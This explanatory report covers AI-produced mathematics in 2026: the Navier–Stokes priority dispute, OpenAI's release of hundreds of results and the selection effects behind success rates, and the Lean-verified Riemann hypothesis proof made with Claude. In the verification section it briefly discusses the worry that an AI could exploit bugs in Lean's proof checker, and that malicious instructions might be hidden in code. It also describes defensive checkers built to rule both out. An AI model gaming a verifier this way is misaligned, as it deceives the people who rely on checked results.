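In a statement released with the results, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and then used their method on the full problem. He said OpenAI had first told him its result involved "very little human input", but that he later learned a whole team had worked on it. The pair had used both OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, and he asked whether OpenAI had used their conversations with its models. He argued that a model would not arrive at this approach in a few days from the problem statement alone.

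detektor.fm's German podcast *Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster und das Millennium-Problem* (2026) reports a claim that OpenAI offered one of the two men the credit for solving the problem if he dropped the other. Sečkár's blog post *25 držiteľov Fieldsovej medaily tvrdí, že AI firmy škodia matematike*, written with AI assistance, identifies the man who received the alleged offer as Buckmaster. Sečkár adds that Buckmaster had not seen OpenAI's proof and said he was not accusing anyone. OpenAI's announcement does not address the alleged offer.

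OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were first to the forced Euler result. It says it contacted them on 6 September to propose a joint announcement that recognised their priority, because the rumour had led it to believe that they had solved Navier–Stokes too. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before they released it, and that it did not access any specific user's data to solve the problem. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely. According to Sečkár, OpenAI said on 10 September that an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's work with its coding tool could not have influenced the result.

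The mathematics provides some evidence about whether the agents copied the pair's approach. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the company's model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. Lei and Ren compared the methods in more detail and found a narrower similarity. Both methods use a larger flow to amplify fine ripples. In Alpöge and Buckmaster's papers, each layer of ripples amplifies the next, which produces the singularity. In OpenAI's proof, the vortex produces the singularity and the ripples only cancel its error.

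This makes it unlikely that the agents adapted the proofs that the pair published in September. It is weaker evidence that they did not use the pair's Navier–Stokes argument, which the pair had not published. OpenAI's Euler result is easier to defend as independent work because, unlike the pair's, it needed no outside force. As with the ART enzymes, it would take an outside audit to settle the matter, and this one would have to cover the agents' messages as well as the training data.

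The rumour probably helped even if nothing else leaked, because a company is more willing to spend millions of dollars on a problem it believes someone has just solved. But OpenAI says it assigned agents to all four statements, which suggests that its researchers didn't learn from the rumour whether to try to prove smoothness or find a singularity.

Other mathematicians have complained about how OpenAI presented its result. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, criticised the company's paper for not properly citing Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster, by contrast, credited them with the ideas behind his own work and said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Three days after the dispute became public, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, signed a declaration about AI companies' conduct in mathematics. According to Sečkár, they accepted that language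 models could solve major open problems, but objected to companies rushing to announce solutions without separating new ideas from borrowed ones.

### The objection to using a force

Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's result was controversial among mathematicians because it depends on a force designed to make the equations fail. Their central question was whether the equations can fail without such a force.

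OpenAI can reply that statement C explicitly allows a force, and that this force stays smooth and finite while the speed becomes infinite. Such forces are also not isolated cases. In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) prove that, for a fluid starting at rest, an arbitrarily small change to any smooth force can produce a singularity. This holds if the size of the change is measured in a way that gives little weight to fine detail, but it is false under stricter measures. Their proof starts with any smooth flow, makes the fluid still in a small region, and inserts a shrunken copy of OpenAI's vortex there.

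The reply successfully defends OpenAI's claim to have solved the official problem, but it doesn't answer the objection that people cared more about the unforced case, since even an arbitrarily small force is still a force. The distinction also affects how impressive the result is, because the problem's age exaggerates how much effort people had put into the version that the agents solved. The Navier–Stokes problem had been open for about 90 years, but Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme of constructing forced singularities was only a few years old.

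### A singularity without a force

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a 79-page paper that claims a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls this stronger than OpenAI's result. If the proof is correct and meets the official conditions, it refutes A if the fluid fills infinite space, or B if it fills a periodic box, and proves the corresponding breakdown statement. On the same day, they and Matei Coiculescu released a proof of an unforced singularity in the Euler equations, which OpenAI's agents had already proved by a different method.

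Tao (2026) says in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the pair made heavy use of AI and followed one of the routes that experts had expected to work. A computer first finds an approximate flow that is "discretely self-similar", meaning that it repeats the same pattern, each time smaller and faster by a fixed factor. The flow can change shape between repetitions. A flow that kept the same shape as it shrank would be simpler, but earlier theorems rule out the most natural flows of that kind.

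The next step is to prove that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one. A simple example is the equation x² = 2. The square of 1.41 is 1.9881, which is too small, and the square of 1.42 is 2.0164, which is too large. An exact solution must therefore lie between 1.41 and 1.42, even though nobody has written down all its digits. For a fluid, mathematicians have to show that the approximate flow almost satisfies the equations and that the remaining error is small enough to correct.

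Ordinary computer arithmetic can't prove this, because it rounds numbers without keeping track of the total error. Buckmaster described the usual remedy, interval arithmetic, in a July talk (theHigherGeometer reposted the abstract). The computer stores a lower and an upper limit for each number, and at every step it rounds the lower one down and the upper one up, so the true value always stays between them. The resulting record of numbers and limits is a numerical certificate, which other people can check by repeating the calculation.

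The proof can't be more reliable than this certificate. Alpöge and Buckmaster released a Lean formalisation with their paper. The numerical limits are as secure as the rest of the formal proof if Lean verifies them itself, but someone has to verify them separately if the formalisation assumes them. Tao doesn't specify which, and neither he nor Globes reports an independent check of the certificate. Until someone publishes one, the unforced result is best treated as a strong claim rather than an established theorem.

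Tao considers the paper's general strategy clear but says the pair still have to produce a properly written proof. According to Globes, they released the paper before they had finished editing it because they feared someone else would publish first.

### Outside checks of OpenAI's proof

OpenAI's forced result has had more scrutiny. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the proof was correct. The written version is 166 pages, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, so reading it closely takes much longer than running the Lean check.

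Lei and Ren's two papers are the most substantial outside examination so far. Lei and Ren claim no original mathematics, but they rewrote the construction in detail and changed some of its steps. For example, their first pulses cancel the vortex's whole error, whereas OpenAI's cancel only its largest part. They also found a simpler way to explain the core of the vortex. They call the result "a major advance" on the Millennium problem. Anyone who reworks a proof this closely has a good chance of noticing a serious gap, but the papers do not replace independent refereeing.

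OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the Millennium Prize. By 21 November, neither its proof nor the proof for the unforced case had completed the Clay institute's two-year wait after publication.

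## Hundreds of open problems at once, and the rate of failure

A single solved problem, such as Navier–Stokes, can't show how often an AI system succeeds, because it may be the one success among many unreported failures. Hundreds of results are harder to attribute to luck. If they come from many fields, they are also harder to explain by a method that works in only one. On 6 October 2026, four weeks after its Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI published hundreds of results from the same unreleased model. Outsiders can calculate the model's success rate only if they also know which problems it failed to solve.

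### What OpenAI released

News reports describe the release as 722 papers, 372 problems or more than 300 findings. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that OpenAI's repository held 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs of it, so the number of families better indicates how many problems the release covers, although some families report only partial progress. The advisory group that OpenAI consulted spoke of solutions to "hundreds" of open questions, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

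The results include a claimed solution to the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction. Another result settles a question from the 1940s about operator algebras. The release also has a new bound on the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply matrices and a theorem about where the zeros of the zeta function can lie.

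OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation. Its staff then picked out the results they considered especially significant, according to Chip's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing power behind the average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports. That would leave people much less room to steer the model than the work on Navier–Stokes, which used 10,000 agents. But Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says people should treat the claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

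It is also unclear who thought of the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI would have come up with some of them, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. The mathematicians suspected the model had posed these questions itself, and OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked. If they are right, the model can do some of what Thomas Wolf says current AI cannot. The success rate would also be harder to interpret, because a model that writes its own questions may tend to produce ones it can answer.

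### Errors, and the results nobody has checked

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, leaving 719. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting hypotheses. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit.

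Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this doesn't measure the error rate because nobody had checked most of the manuscripts closely within a day. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

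Even experts struggled to read some of the papers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recounts that a senior colleague found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician whose blog set out criteria for judging Lean proofs, looked at 30 number theory manuscripts. He considered only seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

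The advisory group does not vouch for the results either. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the group said that its involvement did not validate the results and that publication was only a first step towards understanding them. This contradicts Engadget's report that the group had confirmed them.

### How a low success rate can look impressive

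Selection effects arise when people report successes and leave out failures. Suppose that a system has a 3% chance of solving any given problem on a list of 70, and that its attempts are independent. The chance that it fails on every one is 0.97 multiplied by itself 70 times:

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.97⁷⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.12 = 88%

A system that fails 97% of the time will therefore probably solve at least one problem, which its developer can announce, and on average it will solve two. On a list of 4,000 problems, a success rate of only 0.06% per problem would give a 91% chance of at least one success.

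A large number of successes is much better evidence. At a success rate of 0.06%, the model would solve two or three of the 4,000 problems on average, not hundreds. If 300 of OpenAI's main results hold up and each fully solves a different problem on the list, the model has solved at least 7.5% of the list. The figure could be higher, because OpenAI left out results it considered less significant. But OpenAI selected the problems, and nobody outside the company knows how hard they were on average.

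The calculation also assumes, unrealistically, that every problem is equally hard. A 3% average could come from a system that always solves the same two problems out of 70 and can never solve the rest. This matters when a developer tries the same problem many times. If each attempt has a 3% chance, 100 independent attempts will produce at least one success about 95% of the time, but repeated attempts won't help with a problem the system can't solve.

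Reporting the number of problems attempted was an improvement. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented "a selection of ten results" from GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. Harvey (2026) commented in *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, "The missing number is the denominator." The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged failed attempts but didn't say how many there had been.

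### A list that the developer didn't choose

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published a benchmark on 1 September that avoids most of these problems. It uses questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that these questions had already become an informal benchmark for AI, and that Epoch AI wanted to bring some rigour to their use.

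An episode in October 2025 shows why that was needed. An OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but it had only found solutions that others had already published. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the claim relied on a website run by mathematician Thomas Bloom, where "open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Lean would not have caught this mistake, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not whether it is new.

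Bloom chose the 68 conjectures in Epoch's benchmark from 652 open problems for their difficulty and interest (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). He required that a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. That standard is demanding, but well below the standard for a prize-level result.

In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each system gets one attempt at each conjecture and must prove or disprove it in Lean. The attempt ends when the system succeeds, spends $300 or reaches 72 hours of work. The system has no internet access but can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. The `comparator` tool then checks the proof against Epoch's statement of the conjecture.

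Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on two of 68 conjectures (3%). With so few successes, its underlying success rate on problems of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 10%. Some of the conjectures are also linked. Three concern how many colours are needed to colour a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and there is one conjecture for each number, so proving one would settle all three.

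A full run of the benchmark costs at most $20,400 per model, while the Navier–Stokes proof may have cost millions. The 3% therefore measures what Astra can do cheaply and in one try. Epoch also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets, but it doesn't count those towards any model's score.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. This is some of the best evidence about the unreleased model, because Bloom had fixed the list beforehand and OpenAI couldn't leave out the conjectures its model failed to solve. The model solved at most a quarter of them, but probably far more than the two that Astra solved in its official run. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI's model didn't have to follow Epoch's rules and nobody outside the company knows how many attempts it made.

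### What a developer would have to publish

OpenAI's advisory group asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published the number of problems it had tried, the average computing power per result and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families. It did not publish its prompts, the model's name or the computing power for each problem.

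To judge a success rate, outsiders would need a full list of the problems, including the ones the model failed to solve, and the name of whoever proposed each one. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems, which the company says number in the thousands. Ideally, a developer would finalize the list before the model starts. To keep the list from competitors, the developer could deposit a copy with an independent body and publish it afterwards.

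The developer would also have to report how many attempts it made at each problem and how much computing each one used. OpenAI's average of three hours covers only the results it selected. If the model also spent three hours on each of the other problems, the whole evaluation took about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for every family that OpenAI published. That is still a short time for solving a serious open problem, but it is more than ten times the average OpenAI reported.

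Outsiders would also need the prompts, because a prompt's wording can give away part of the answer, as in Hassabis's general relativity test. Finally, the developer should decide in advance what counts as a success. A complete solution with a Lean proof should count for more than partial progress in a paper that nobody has checked.

### Awe and anger

Some mathematicians thought the release was historic. Michael Douglas of Harvard University said it marked the start of a new era and was more important than the Navier–Stokes result. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote that the theorem about the zeta function would have earned a person "an instant Fields Medal".

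The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), a group of mathematicians that had announced its founding on 12 September, took the opposite view, describing the publication of more than 700 files at once as a display of power rather than scholarship and urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Its website argues that mathematical progress requires human expertise, which people develop through writing and careful thinking, and that automating this work undermines the field. A higher success rate would not answer this objection and would, if anything, make it more pressing.

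The Association for Human Mathematics' position could also affect how quickly mathematicians check the results. In October, its *Members* page listed 808 people who had promised not to provide AI companies with labour, mathematical knowledge, consultation or publicity. Members can still read OpenAI's papers, but some may not want to spend months repairing them.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on quantum computing, has felt both awe and weariness. In November, after an AI system had proved a conjecture that bears his name, he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026). In it, he calls the October release the "Mathocalypse dump" and wonders whether people will ever have time to digest so many solutions.

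### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the conjecture in 2009. It concerns polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The degree, d, is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term. A variable's influence measures how much the polynomial's value typically changes when that variable flips. They conjectured that if the value varies substantially across random inputs, at least one variable has an influence of at least 1 divided by some fixed power of d, no matter how many variables there are.

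Two examples show why the conjecture is plausible. The average of a million variables has degree 1 and no variable influences it much, but it hardly varies because it is almost always close to 1/2. A majority vote among the same variables, which equals 1 if most of them are 1 and 0 otherwise, varies a great deal even though each variable has little influence. But a polynomial needs a very high degree to express it, so the conjecture allows the influences to be small.

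A 1998 result connects the conjecture to quantum computing. If a quantum algorithm looks up T bits of its input, its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits with degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can imitate the algorithm by repeatedly finding the most influential bit, looking it up and substituting its value into the polynomial. The conjecture implies that once no influential bit remains, the polynomial is nearly constant, so the computer can estimate the quantum algorithm's chance of answering "yes".

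The process doesn't take too long, because the influences add up to at most a fixed multiple of d, and on average each lookup uses up part of that total. So for yes-or-no questions about random data, quantum computers can't reduce the number of lookups by more than a fixed power on most inputs. This doesn't affect Shor's algorithm for factoring, which exploits a repeating pattern instead of random data.

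In early November, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof that some variable always has an influence of at least roughly 1/d⁶. David Turturean and Jim Halverson led the work, which used the company's research software and an internal Claude model. Aaronson says he doesn't know how much the software contributed.

When Aaronson wrote about the proof, he did not yet understand it, but he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had gone through it and understood it. Four of those experts, Guy Blanc of MIT and Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan of Stanford University, had already written an account for human readers. The people who complained about OpenAI's manuscripts wanted explanations of this kind, but it took four specialists to write one for a single theorem, and explaining hundreds of results would take far more of specialists'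 time.

The proof was correct, but people misread its significance. The theorem rules out only a kind of quantum advantage that Aaronson and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist. Yet Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told his 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead.

Aaronson was surprised that OpenAI's October release had not included the conjecture. He assumed the company had tried it and wondered whether it was really so much harder than the problems the model had solved. OpenAI could answer him by publishing its list of failures.

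## The Riemann hypothesis: a checked proof that nobody yet fully understands

OpenAI chose which of its October results to publish, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss as a favourable selection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that earlier AI proofs might have settled famous problems that happened to be easy for machines, but that this was the challenge people had most often named in advance. Several independent programs have checked the proof, which Levent Alpöge developed with Claude, but nobody fully understands it yet, including Alpöge.

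### How the zeros control the primes

The zeta function takes a number s and adds up the reciprocals of all the whole numbers raised to the power s:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

At s = 2, for example, the total is about 1.645. Leonhard Euler noticed that multiplying one factor for each prime gives the same result:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2^(−s)) × 1/(1 − 3^(−s)) × 1/(1 − 5^(−s)) × …

Dunn (2026) explains in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* that this works because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. So multiplying out the factors produces each term of the sum once. A function defined with all the whole numbers therefore contains information about the primes.

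The sum has a finite total only when s is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians call these zeros trivial because they understand them completely. All the other zeros have real parts between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that their real parts are all 1/2, so they lie on a line called the critical line.

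In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) restates the Riemann hypothesis as an equivalent claim about primes. Suppose each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances for the numbers up to a million predicts about 78,627 primes. There are 78,498, so the prediction is off by 129. The claim is that the error for numbers up to n never gets much larger than √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million.

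Each zero adds a wave to the error, and the wave's height grows roughly as n raised to the power of the zero's real part. If all the real parts are 1/2, the error at n = 1 trillion can't be much more than a million. A zero with real part 3/4 would allow errors of around a billion. The zeros are symmetric about the critical line, so any zero to the left of it would have a partner to the right, which would make the error larger.

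Counting primes can't settle whether the hypothesis is true. The prediction is too high for every n anyone has checked, but John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low for infinitely many larger values. Computers had also found trillions of zeros on the critical line, but a single exception further out would refute the hypothesis.

### Earlier AI results on the zeros

AI systems had already made progress on the zeros twice in 2026. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the share of zeros proven to be on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The programmer Jarred Sumner had asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis itself, and this result was a by-product. The paper, Claude (2026), names the model as its author.

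This didn't bring a full proof visibly closer. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at the University of Oxford, saw no route from these methods to the hypothesis, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. Even a share of 100% wouldn't prove the hypothesis, because the share is a limit taken over more and more zeros, and infinitely many exceptions could still exist if they were rare enough.

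Aaronson recounts that by October, AI had also proved that no non-trivial zero is more than 3/8 from the critical line, so their real parts lie between 1/8 and 7/8. He says this already had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof would have. The result rules out the worst errors in counting primes but still permits errors far larger than √n.

### Six weeks of work with Claude

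Alpöge is a number theorist who was a junior fellow at Harvard before joining Anthropic. As a student, he hoped to work on the hypothesis decades later, so he tried to learn any mathematics that might help. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the work began in earnest on 6 October, he turned to a sum over the primes on 20 October, and he and Claude made the decisive advance on 15 November by combining several methods.

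A day later they had a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. These control how primes are distributed within sequences such as the numbers ending in 7.

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), drawing on the Associated Press, reports that before announcing the proof, Alpöge messaged Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to ask permission, because the company was about to make its stock market debut. On 20 November he posted the Lean code and a four-page note instead of a conventional paper. He did not specify in the note which version of Claude he had used, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

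He describes the argument as based on one that Sergei Stepanov devised in the late 1960s for an easier version of the hypothesis. That version concerns equations in modular arithmetic, and proving it means showing that the number of solutions is close to the expected number. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a zero at every solution, each repeated many times. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, even counting repeats, so if a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a tenfold zero at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions.

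The repeats make the bound strong, and they had also kept the method from working for ordinary primes. Mathematicians differentiate a polynomial to check whether it has a repeated zero, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had a simplified problem in which two quite different ideas worked together, and he steered the research towards a corresponding situation for the Riemann hypothesis.

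Alpöge credits Claude with much of what followed, and wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". He singles out Claude's suggestion to study the primes up to X by chaining together about √X theta lifts, which means around a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. A theta lift converts one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another with a different kind of symmetry. In the proof, each lift plays the same role as an extra repeat in Stepanov's argument.

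### How the argument works

*The architecture of the announced proof*, an online guide by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the argument into an estimate about primes and two steps that turn this estimate into the hypothesis. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) starts from this quantity:

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y ln y + (1 + γ)y

The sum runs over the whole numbers n up to y. Λ(n) is ln p if n is a prime p or a power of p, and zero otherwise, and γ is a constant, about 0.577. At y = 10, only 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 contribute, and the sum is about 9.11. The remaining terms come to about −7.25, so G(10) is about 1.86. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) stays within roughly 0.046 × √y of 1.84, as it does at y = 10.

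The hard part of the proof shows that combinations of sums like this one are at most x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes. This bound holds for every x from Y to Y^(3/2), a range such as 10,000 to 1 million, and there are arbitrarily large suitable values of Y.

Suppose a zero had real part 0.6. It would make the combined sum swing above and below its usual value by about x^0.6. With ε = 0.01, the ceiling is x^0.59, so the swings would exceed it in a window far enough out. The zero therefore can't exist. No lower bound is needed because the swings go both ways, and the positive weights in the combinations keep the zero's effect from canceling out. The same reasoning excludes every zero to the right of the critical line, and the symmetry of the zeros then excludes those to the left.

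Experts can follow these later steps, and Naskręcki's guide records separate computer checks of them that assume the ceiling. Proving the ceiling is much harder and requires the chains of theta lifts and several other large areas of modern number theory.

The most detailed attempt so far to explain the proof stops at the same place. Rubinstein (2026) wrote *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page working draft, with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The draft proves two easier estimates from known theorems, then deduces the hypothesis from those estimates and the ceiling. It gives thirteen hypotheses in classical language that together would imply the ceiling, but it doesn't prove any of them outright.

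On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a shorter route to the conclusion. It needs information about a sum over primes only at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on). Holtz states that she does not derive the arithmetic bound, so in early December a reader could learn why the bound implies the Riemann hypothesis but had to rely on the Lean code for the bound itself.

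### What the software checked

Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge's was different because anyone with a big enough computer could test it. Its code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. On 21 November, a day after he released it, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it and certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

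By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and all had obtained the same exported proof. Sutherland (2026) describes particularly thorough checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He found that all the files compiled without errors and that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one, byte for byte, so nobody had altered a definition in it.

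People had to judge the definition of the hypothesis for themselves. In Mathlib's version, the hypothesis is that every complex number s at which the zeta function equals zero has real part 1/2, excluding the trivial zeros and s = 1, where the zeta function is infinite but must still be assigned some value in Lean. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll described this formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), well before there was a proof to fit it to.

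Two independent tools, `comparator` and a comparison mode in the checker `con-leche`, confirmed that Alpöge had proved this exact statement. The communities' certificate covers whether the code states the real problem, although the Hindustan Times reported that nobody outside Alpöge's team had confirmed this.

Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof itself. Nanoda took 28 minutes on Sutherland's machine. Lean4lean accepted all but five files at first, then accepted those five when he let it run for more steps. Older versions of two checkers gave no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the code, but a newer version of one of them accepted the proof that evening. Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, repeated the main checks from Alpöge's original files and found no errors.

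A sceptic could still worry that Claude had exploited a bug in Lean. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. In response, he wrote `con-leche`, a checker that comes with a formal proof, based on ordinary set theory, that it can't accept a proof of a false statement. This covers both mistakes in the program and flaws in Lean's logic. Breitner adds that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

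Volunteers also ran the checkers on an exported copy that contains only the raw proof, so malicious instructions hidden in the original code couldn't interfere. Together, these checks are much stronger evidence than mathematicians have for most published theorems. Maynard put his confidence at 98 or 99%, according to the Hindustan Times.

### How much of the proof is Claude's

The checks don't establish who found the argument. The main evidence is Alpöge's own account, and he works for the company that makes Claude. He says he chose the direction and Claude supplied many of the crucial steps.

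Some of his admissions make this credible. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that he claims only limited mastery of the higher-rank automorphic forms on which the proof depends. He also warned that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". He could hardly have worked out those parts himself and used Claude only to write them up. But his choice of approach drew on years of preparation that most Claude users don't have.

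The August attempt is a rough comparison. Sumner asked Claude for a proof of the hypothesis and got a result about 67.2% of the zeros. Alpöge's guidance may explain why the November attempt succeeded, but Claude may also have improved by then, and the October result had shown that progress on the zeros was possible. The August paper includes an appendix on how Claude found its result and states what each person did. A similar record for the Riemann proof, with the prompts and the abandoned approaches, would let outsiders judge Claude's contribution much better.

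Repeating the work would be even more informative. Someone who isn't a number theorist could give the same model only the problem, with no mathematics written after 6 October, and see how far it got. A proof would suggest that Alpöge's steering was dispensable, while many failures would suggest that his contribution was essential.

A person may also have come close without any AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a different proof of the generalised hypothesis. According to Understanding AI, Masullo had shared his work with other mathematicians months earlier. Mowshowitz notes that the manuscript is 940 pages long and that Masullo himself says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. If he can repair it, that would show the hypothesis was within reach of an unaided mathematician in 2026,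 and Claude's success would look somewhat less superhuman.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The original code was far longer than the argument required. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the final argument accounts for only 6.6% of it. The rest builds the tools, many of them established theories that nobody had yet added to Mathlib. Only one file contained comments. Volunteers tried to shrink the code by deleting whatever the main theorems didn't use, but this would have removed only about 8%, and they couldn't get the trimmed version to compile.

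Many news outlets repeated Alpöge's statement that the written proof came to more than 250,000 pages. He explained on 23 November that he had been joking, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The next day he wrote on X that the code "is full of garbage".

On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released two much shorter versions of the proof, which he had produced with colleagues and Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and includes explanations for readers. The other has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Sernau said he had expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications that cut across the original files, and then put the result back into compact form. Some sections needed entirely new arguments. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, and people gave direction and advice.

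Both short versions prove the same five theorems as the original. Rubinstein finished checking the 76,000-line version on 26 November, and six checkers accepted it. An ordinary computer with 12 processor cores can build it in an hour or two, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. The shortened code is still hard to understand, and no mathematician had read it from beginning to end when Sernau released it.

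### Whether a proof has to explain

Alpöge's decision to publish a proof that he couldn't fully explain divided mathematicians. The Hindustan Times reports that Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous". Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge using the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. Calegari argued that Alpöge had found the volume with the proof and taken it off the shelf, and had never claimed to have written it in the traditional sense.

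Later events favour Calegari's side. Within a week of the release, other people had verified the proof, drafted a long guide to it and cut the proof to a small fraction of its length. Alpöge would probably have needed months to do as much alone. But Conrad's complaint has some force if researchers routinely release proofs this way. The person who releases a proof gets credit immediately, while others do the work of understanding it and may get much less credit.

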